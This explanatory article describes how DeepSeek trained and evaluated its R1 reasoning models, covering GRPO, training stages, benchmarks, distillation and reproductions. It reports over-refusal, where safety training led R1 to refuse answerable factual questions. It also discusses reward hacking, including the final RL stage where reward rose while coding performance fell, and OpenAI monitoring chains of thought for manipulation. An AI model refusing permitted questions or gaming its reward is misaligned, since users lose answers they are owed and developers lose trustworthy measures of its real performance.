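# DeepSeek-R1: an open reasoning model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning

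## Before R1: o1 and DeepSeek's own earlier work, to the end of 2024

DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released the large language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Anyone can download its parameters under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before answering a question it writes out its working at length, trying approaches, checking them and sometimes abandoning them. It learned to do this mainly through trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, where it was rewarded for attempts that an automatic check found correct. Its scores came close to those of o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier without disclosing its training method.

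A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. It first learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained to follow instructions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes the usual next steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces responses, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make higher-reward responses more likely. The reward commonly comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers have trained, typically on human preferences, to score responses. For arithmetic or code, a fixed program can score responses instead, by comparing the answer with the correct one or running tests.

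A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its answer. Researchers had known since 2022 that telling a language model to think step by step makes it better at such problems, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialized extension of that trick. OpenAI trained the chain of thought, whereas earlier users had only asked for one.

### OpenAI's o1

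OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT the same day. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model had learned through large-scale RL to refine its chain of thought, correct its mistakes and change approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored 12% (the announcement's appendix gives 9.3%). Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. On the programming site Codeforces, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors. But on some language tasks, human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

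The most useful part of OpenAI's o1 announcement for other laboratories was probably a pair of plots. One showed AIME accuracy rising as OpenAI used more computation for RL, and the other showed it rising as the model used more computation for each answer. Both plots had a logarithmic axis for computation, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. Still, both methods could improve a model without a larger base model or more text.

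OpenAI did not explain how to build a model like o1. Users saw only a model-generated summary of its chain of thought. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor an unaltered chain for signs of manipulation, so it could not train the chain to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited competitive advantage. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that the company threatened to cut off users who tried to coax the reasoning out of the model.

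OpenAI released the full o1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on December 5, alongside a new $200-a-month plan, according to VentureBeat (2024). In the system card of that date, which is mostly about safety tests, OpenAI (2024) again attributed the model's abilities to RL and listed public, licensed and in-house data as broad categories of training data. The section on training doesn't give the model's size, identify the algorithm or describe the reward. OpenAI gave a better clue to its training method in the same series of launches, when it offered outside developers "reinforcement fine-tuning" of its reasoning models and recommended it for tasks that are easy to grade against a correct answer.

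### What outsiders thought it would take

In the lecture slides *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter sorted the guesses about how o1 worked into four groups. OpenAI might have sampled many solutions and trained on the ones that passed a check. It might have rewarded individual reasoning steps, or used search as in AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. Or it might have taught the model directly to correct its own errors.

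The best evidence at the time favored step rewards. An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong; a process reward adds up scores for the steps along the way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the current view of the trade-off. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a checker exists, but they do not show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they need more expensive data and leave more room for reward hacking, which means gaining reward without doing the task better. In 2023 the denser feedback seemed worth these drawbacks. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models that differed only in their supervision, using each to pick the best of 500 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Step-level supervision did clearly better at every amount of training data. By that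 November, *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) described this as the field's general finding. At DeepSeek, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model by RL with each kind of reward in *DeepSeekMath* and also got better results from step scores.

The experiment with 500 solutions tested only how well reward models score finished work. A reward model that does this well may still be a poor training target, because thousands of training steps against it may raise the scores without improving the solutions.

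Tree search was the other favored approach. A search program keeps several partial solutions, scores them, and extends the promising ones. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a December 2024 roadmap for reproducing o1, combined search with dense rewards. The rewards would guide the search, the search would generate better solutions, and the model would learn from those. But Nathan Lambert, who had leaned towards search in an earlier post, described how OpenAI could have built o1 without it in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. DeepSeek would try step rewards and tree search for R1 and give up on both.

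### DeepSeek's preview and its base model

On November 20, 2024, DeepSeek released its first public answer to o1, a chatbot running DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview. It claimed performance at the level of o1-preview on AIME and MATH and promised open models (DeepSeek, 2024). *Reasoning Revealed*, a news article on the launch, gives the company's figures of 52.5% on AIME, against 44.6% for o1-preview, and 91.6% on MATH, against 85.5%. The two models nearly tied on Codeforces, with ratings of 1,450 for DeepSeek's and 1,428 for o1-preview. DeepSeek's model trailed on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and a second coding test. Its AIME accuracy rose from 21% with under 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000, so DeepSeek had reproduced at least the second of OpenAI's two plots.

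DeepSeek's preview model also let users read its chain of thought. In the forum discussion *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, one participant had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to think. Another found that the model matched o1-preview on high-school competition problems but was worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

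R1-Lite used a smaller base model than the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2.5. R1 would start from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek released in December. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Many of its layers consist of separate small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so only about 37 billion parameters are used for any one token. The design fails if the router sends too many tokens to the same few experts. DeepSeek therefore added an adjustable bias to each expert's routing score, lowering it when the expert received too many tokens and raising it when it received too few. The model also used a compressed form of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, to reduce the memory needed for long texts. These reductions in computation and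 memory matter for RL on long chains of thought because the model has to write enormous amounts of text to generate its own training data.

DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens and called it the strongest open base model at the time, especially in code and mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* says the training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately included, but acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It also says that the large share of mathematics and code exposed the base model to a good deal of written reasoning. V3-Base had therefore been trained on worked solutions, including machine-written ones, before any RL began, which affects how much credit R1's later RL can be given.

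DeepSeek had already trained the chat version of V3 on the outputs of an R1-series model, a technique called distillation. But it built R1 from V3-Base, which had no such training.

### GRPO, the learning algorithm

R1's training also used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in February 2024 for the RL stage of *DeepSeekMath*, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. GRPO is a variant of the standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs less computation.

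Any such algorithm has to estimate how much better or worse a response did than expected, which is called the advantage. PPO gets its expectation from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict from each point in a response how much reward is still to come. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well because, as Shao and colleagues note, the reward usually arrives only at the last token, but the value model needs an accurate prediction at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a reasoning model's long chain of thought may revise or contradict what it said earlier, which makes it hard to predict from the first part of a response how it will end.

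GRPO does without the prediction. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ responses, each response receives a reward $r_i$, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$, so a mistaken step in a successful solution gets as much credit as the step that corrected it. Training can favor the correction over the mistake only by averaging across many samples.

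The model, with parameters $\theta$, then changes so as to increase this objective, an average over questions $q$ and sampled responses $o_i$:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1$$

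Here $J_i$ is the contribution of response $i$, $L_i$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability that a version of the model assigns to a token, given the question and the preceding tokens.

The probability ratio $\rho$ compares the current model with the version that wrote the responses. Raising $\rho$ for a token makes that token more likely, which increases the objective if the advantage is positive and reduces it if the advantage is negative.

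The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much based on one batch. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.30 when the model wrote it. The objective stops improving once that probability rises to 0.36 if the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.24 if it is negative. The clip matters when a training run makes several updates from the same batch. It had no effect in *DeepSeekMath*, because the researchers made a single update per batch of responses and $\rho$ was still 1 when they made it.

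The KL penalty, $\beta D$, keeps the model close to a reference version, usually the model produced by SFT. $D$ is zero where the two give a token the same probability and positive where they differ. Users of PPO normally subtract such a penalty from the reward at every token, and according to *DeepSeek-R1* the total may discourage long responses. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward. Some later users of GRPO, including *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drop the penalty altogether so that the model can explore more.

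### A worked example

If 4 of a group of 16 responses to one problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

| Correct out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
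|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.9375 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

A single correct response to a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, and a single wrong response to an easy one gets a large negative advantage. When all 16 responses are correct, or none is, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero; *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant that discards such groups. Either way, the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem. The method therefore depends heavily on the quality of the base model, which must sometimes solve a problem before RL can make correct answers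 more frequent.

### How GRPO compared with the alternatives

Shao and colleagues ran GRPO on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 responses to each. A reward model scored the responses, whereas DeepSeek later used fixed rules for R1's reasoning problems. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In a separate test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat a simpler method that also sampled fresh responses throughout training but reinforced all correct responses equally and ignored wrong ones. The researchers attributed the difference to GRPO's graded rewards and penalties.

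DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on MATH using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the outcome depended on one PPO setting, λ. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly as well with λ at 1.0.

λ controls how far PPO trusts its value model. The final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of λ to the power of 100, which is about 0.006 when λ is 0.95, so nearly everything that token learns comes from the value model's predictions. At 1.0 the reward arrives undiminished. The result fits DeepSeek's complaint that those predictions are poor, though it is one task on one fairly small model. It makes a case for GRPO on cost, since PPO needs the extra tuning and a second large network, and for a model the size of V3-Base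 that second network would be a serious burden. It is not evidence that GRPO learns anything a well-tuned PPO cannot.

*DeepSeekMath* also compared the model before and after RL by sampling many answers to each problem. After RL, the majority answer was right more often, but the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts (pass@k) did not rise. Shao and colleagues concluded that RL had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach, but had not improved its fundamental capabilities. They suspected that this was partly because their setup used only questions from the SFT data and a plain sampling method.

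## January 2025: how R1-Zero and R1 were trained, and how they scored

DeepSeek released two large reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, on January 20, 2025. It made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning (RL) to V3-Base without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beforehand. R1, the model for everyday use, went through two rounds of SFT and two of RL.

DeepSeek wanted to try RL alone because a model that first learns to imitate human-written solutions may explore less once RL begins. Such solutions often omit the points where the writer checks and reconsiders, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper.

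### R1-Zero

V3-Base could only continue text, so DeepSeek placed each question inside a template. The template described a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a problem and then answers it, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. DeepSeek left out any instruction to check the work or use a particular method, so that it could see what the model developed by itself.

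Each response could earn two rewards of equal weight, one for accuracy and one for format. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between the right tags. A fixed program computed the accuracy reward, which in mathematics was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Once every response in a group follows the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each total, so it cancels out of GRPO's advantages and only accuracy affects them.

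DeepSeek's reasoning questions for RL included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 bugs to fix in real software, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check with a program. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time, even if the reasoning before it was bad.

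DeepSeek did not use a reward model to train R1-Zero because it had found that a long RL run with one may lead to reward hacking. Retraining the reward model also takes more computation and complicates the process.

At each training step, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that. From time to time, it replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest version of the model being trained, because a penalty for moving away from V3-Base would have limited the model's progress over such a long run.

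The share of AIME 2024 problems that R1-Zero solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper gives the final figure as 77.9%, so the higher figure dates from September 2025 at the latest. The two versions of the paper also differ on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (73.3% in January, 75.8% later), but agree on the other main mathematics and coding tests.

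Even R1-Zero's lower AIME figure was close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1 in September 2024. R1-Zero scored slightly higher than that version of o1 on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH (95.9% against 94.8%), but its Codeforces rating in programming was much lower (1,444 against 1,843). Most of its improvement in mathematics came on hard problems. It soon solved over 90% of the easier problems in MATH, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% during training. Its responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its own steps.

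But R1-Zero was not a usable assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read, and it mixed languages within a single chain of thought, probably because V3-Base had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, it met all the formatting instructions in only 46.6% of prompts, against 86.1% for the chat version of V3. On Aider, a test of editing existing code, it scored 12.2% against V3's 49.6%. The language problem may depend on the task, since ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) describes little or no incoherence when the foundation ran R1-Zero on its own abstract puzzles.

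### R1's four stages

DeepSeek built R1 to keep this reasoning ability while making the output easier to read. The table shows R1's scores at each stage of training, with R1-Zero's for comparison. All figures are percentages. LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 58.8 | 17.1 |
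| After cold start | 59.0 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| After first RL stage | 74.0 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| After second SFT stage | 78.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| R1, after second RL stage | 79.8 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

**Cold start.** DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning, most of which came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each problem, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and used V3 to tidy them up and translate the reasoning into the question's language. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it using their versions as a guide, and people checked the results.

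For contest programming problems, whose official tests are not public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate tests. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected from the rest those that known incorrect solutions failed.

R1 learned to reason aloud as "I" at this stage. R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek chose the first person because users find it more engaging, but acknowledged that it may lead them to trust the model more than they should. It also warned that the vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

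The resulting model scored much lower than R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. But V3-Base had started at 15.6%, so a few thousand examples had closed about 70% of the gap between its score and R1-Zero's. The new model already did better than R1-Zero on the harder programming problems.

**RL with a language reward.** DeepSeek then ran RL as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward to stop the model from mixing languages. The reward was the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language mixing grew steadily worse without this reward but not with it. The reward barely affected performance in mathematics and slightly lowered it in programming, a loss DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

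**SFT on 800,000 samples.** DeepSeek used the model from the previous stage to write solutions to a large set of problems, and kept only the correct ones. For problems that a fixed program could not grade, V3 compared the answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed solutions whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from V3's own SFT data. The final set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, and three quarters were mathematics or code.

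DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these solutions instead of continuing to train the model that had written them. R1 therefore inherited no parameter updates from R1-Zero or the first RL stage, and learned from their results only by imitating text. That was evidently enough, since the fine-tuned model scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for the model that had written the solutions.

The last stage, reinforcement learning for general use, ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning problems. For everything else, it used two reward models, both trained on ranked responses. One scored the helpfulness of the final answer only, to interfere less with the reasoning. The other scored the harmlessness of both the reasoning and the answer.

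DeepSeek used the general questions and the reward models only for the last 400 steps because of reward hacking. When it trained against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. The likely cause was systematic bias in the reward model's scores, and GRPO may add to the problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If 16 answers to a request are about equally good, their scores differ mostly because of the reward model's errors, but the division makes those differences count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong solution.

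This stage also made R1 more likely to refuse to answer. It scored 63.7% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, below V3's 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to refusals R1 had learned in safety training, and said R1 could have scored over 70% without that training.

R1 was a far better assistant than R1-Zero, scoring 83.3% against 46.6% on IFEval and 53.3% against 12.2% on Aider. But R1-Zero scored higher on GPQA Diamond (75.8% against 71.5%) and on China's 2024 high-school mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%). Training R1 to be readable and helpful seems to have made it somewhat worse at hard problems.

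### What DeepSeek tried and gave up

DeepSeek had also tried the two methods that outsiders thought most likely to explain o1. One was to reward individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to judge whether a step was right, because models weren't accurate enough and human labeling couldn't supply enough data. Using a network to score steps also invites reward hacking. DeepSeek agreed that such a network is good at picking the best of several finished solutions, which is what *Let's Verify Step by Step* had tested, but in its large RL runs the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

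For tree search, DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into tagged steps and used a value model to decide which partial answers to extend. It trained both models on the solutions that the search found, then searched again with the improved models, much as AlphaZero does. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess position, which allows a few dozen moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each partial answer. The search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. Like PPO's value model, the one guiding each step of the search was hard to train, and DeepSeek could not train it well enough for each round to improve on the last.

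DeepSeek published no scores for either trial and said its failures did not prove that the methods could not work. The trials show that a lab could get close to o1's results without these methods.

Its first attempts at RL on small base models failed too. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model wrote longer but repetitive responses as training went on, and their AIME scores barely improved. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and concluded that RL from a base model needs a large one. Another DeepSeek experiment suggests that size isn't the only factor. After RL, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

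### Was R1 as good as o1?

In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The comparison is with the December 17, 2024 version of o1.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 | The same exam a year later | 11.3 of 15 | 12.0 of 15 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
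| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's main scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. The two companies may have used different prompts, numbers of attempts or grading, so the small gaps in the table mean little. R1's lead on AIME 2024, for example, is less than a tenth of one problem on a fifteen-question exam.

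The claim of parity holds up for contest mathematics and contest programming. It is weaker for science questions and for Aider, and DeepSeek admitted that it had done little RL on software engineering. The claim is wrong for SimpleQA, where GPT-4o, which does no long reasoning, also scored well above R1, at 38.2%. Longer reasoning doesn't help much with a fact that the model never learned, so the gap probably reflects what the base models had memorized.

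AIME 2024 is also a doubtful test, because its problems were online before DeepSeek finished collecting V3-Base's training data in July 2024. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also took its RL mathematics problems only from competitions before 2023. But it acknowledged that the filter would miss paraphrased problems, and Balunovic and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. AIME 2025 is better evidence because it took place after R1's release. R1 dropped to about 75% on it while o1 stayed at 80%, which put o1 ahead by less than one problem.

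Two other early tests used problems or judgments that DeepSeek did not control. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers to their own questions, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model four days after its release, in a ranking that corrected for length and formatting. ARC Prize tested the models on unpublished problems from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. R1 scored 15.8% and R1-Zero 14%, while o1 scored 20.5%, 31% or 35% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. At its lowest setting, o1 used about as many tokens per puzzle as R1 (7,000 against 6,000) but cost seven times as much.

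R1's scores depend on long answers. On 366 problems from competitions held in 2024, it solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. It used under 7,000 on easy problems and over 18,000 on the hardest, although its reward did not specify how many tokens to use on each problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, and a majority vote over 16 attempts barely improved its score. R1 was weaker in geometry and combinatorics than in algebra and number theory.

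### The distilled models

DeepSeek released six smaller models along with R1. It made them by fine-tuning existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 samples it had used for R1, without an RL stage.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 1,189 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 1,205 |
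| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 1,481 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1,691 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 1,633 |
| OpenAI o1-mini, for comparison | 63.6% | 60.0% | 1,820 |

DeepSeek called the 32B and 70B models equal to o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. They scored higher than o1-mini on AIME and GPQA Diamond and lower on Codeforces. The smallest model, which can run on a laptop, scored three times GPT-4o's 9.3% on AIME but far lower than GPT-4o in science.

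DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could learn as much from its own RL as from distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32B distilled model, for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. As with R1-Zero, each step used 32 questions with 16 responses per question. The model generated the responses for 16 updates at a time, so GRPO's clipping took effect.

With RL alone, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, about level with the 50.0% scored by QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size. The distilled version scored 72.6% and also beat the RL-only version on every other test that DeepSeek reported, including LiveCodeBench (57.2% to 40.2%).

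This is a clear case for distillation for anyone who wants a good small model and has access to a stronger one. The comparison is uneven, though, because the distilled model benefited from the computation DeepSeek had spent on training R1, a model twenty times its size. Distillation also requires someone to train the stronger model first, and DeepSeek expected that going beyond the best existing models would still take larger base models and more RL. DeepSeek found that adding RL to the distilled models improved them considerably, but it released only the versions without RL and left that work to others.

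## 2025 to 2026: explanations, reproductions and the Nature paper

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper gave the order of R1's training stages but few details of the data, the rewards or the cost. Outsiders could still explain the method within days and rebuild parts of it within months. DeepSeek supplied most of the missing details in the *Nature* version of September 2025 and in a longer second version of the original paper in January 2026.

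### What outsiders could work out

Jay Alammar's guide on languagemodels.co, *The Illustrated DeepSeek-R1*, drew attention to the unnamed model that wrote R1's 600,000 reasoning samples. Paying people to write that many long solutions would have been far too expensive. A few thousand examples (Alammar guessed 5,000) were enough to begin training a model that could write the samples after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later named this model R1-Dev2 and published its scores. Alammar also suggested that language models could write tests for checking code, and DeepSeek turned out to have done much the same for contest problems.

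In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published the day after the release, Nathan Lambert listed what DeepSeek had not described: its training problems, the relative size of its rewards, the mix of questions in the last stage, and the software that ran RL on such a large model. Later versions of the R1 paper cover all four.

The training software has to fit writing responses, scoring them and updating the model into the same memory on the GPUs (the chips that do the computation). According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek moved each network out of that memory as soon as its job was done, and ran the slow code tests while the GPUs were busy with other work. A whole batch has to wait for its longest response, so DeepSeek also sped up generation by having V3 draft several tokens ahead and then check them.

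### Reproductions

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out to rebuild R1 in public with *Open R1* (2025). The project planned to reproduce the distilled models first, then R1-Zero's RL, then the full sequence of stages. It completed the first step in May 2025, using 350,000 checked solutions written by R1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size in the same comparison. It was also slightly ahead on science and code but behind on MATH-500 (89.0% against 93.5%). The project lists no later milestones.

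Hugging Face also retested DeepSeek's six distilled models. Its scores on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench were within 2.5 points of DeepSeek's. On AIME 2024, five of the six models scored about 3 to 7 points lower than DeepSeek had reported. The cause was probably a difference in setup other than the number of responses sampled per problem, which Hugging Face had thought was the likely explanation. DeepSeek later said it had sampled 64 responses per AIME problem, the same number as Hugging Face.

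Reproducing the RL was harder. Yu and colleagues (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried it in *DAPO* with Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek had used for its small-scale RL run. Plain GRPO took the model to only 30% on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47%. The team closed the gap with a series of changes.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
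| + ignore responses cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| + penalize responses gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| + give every token in the batch equal weight | 42% |
| + replace groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

The full method beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps, and the team released its code and 17,000 training problems.

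The third row of the table concerns GRPO's clip. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Rare choices therefore stay rare, and the model's responses become more alike. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged. DeepSeek seems to have met the same problem. The list of contributions in *DeepSeek-R1* credits Zhibin Gou with "a large PPO clipping strategy to enhance GRPO performance". The January 2025 version had not explained this strategy.

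### Two biases in GRPO

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found faults in the GRPO formula. One is that it divides each response's contribution by its length. If 4 of 16 responses in a group are correct, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, which is −0.00058 per token for a 1,000-token response but only a tenth of that for a 10,000-token one. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. It also rewards short correct answers more per token than long ones, so the model is pushed toward shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

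The other fault comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is about half as large when 1 or 15 of 16 responses are correct as when 8 are. Dividing by it therefore roughly doubles the weight of very hard and very easy questions relative to those of medium difficulty.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. In their experiments, wrong answers stopped growing longer and accuracy did not fall. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight GPUs. DAPO also deals with the length bias, by weighting tokens equally, but it keeps the division by the standard deviation.

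DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's lengthening responses as the model learning to spend more time on hard problems. The length bias could account for some of that growth, but how much is uncertain, because *DeepSeek-R1* gives the objective for whole responses and, unlike *DeepSeekMath*, shows no division by length. The longer responses can't have been only padding, since R1-Zero's accuracy rose along with them.

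### The "aha moment"

The best-known passage in the January 2025 paper shows an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on an equation with nested square roots. Partway through, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek took this as a sign that RL alone can lead a model to develop advanced ways of solving problems.

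One example could not show that RL had produced the behavior, and DeepSeek later added measurements. Three people listed words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". R1-Zero used these words five to seven times as often at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

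These counts are weaker evidence than they look. R1-Zero's responses had grown so much longer that a raw count of almost any common word would have risen several-fold. The list also includes "but" and "however", which do not always signal a change of mind. DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, close to the point where the use of "wait" rose sharply. The model may have learned a new strategy then, or the higher limit may have given it more room to use one it already had.

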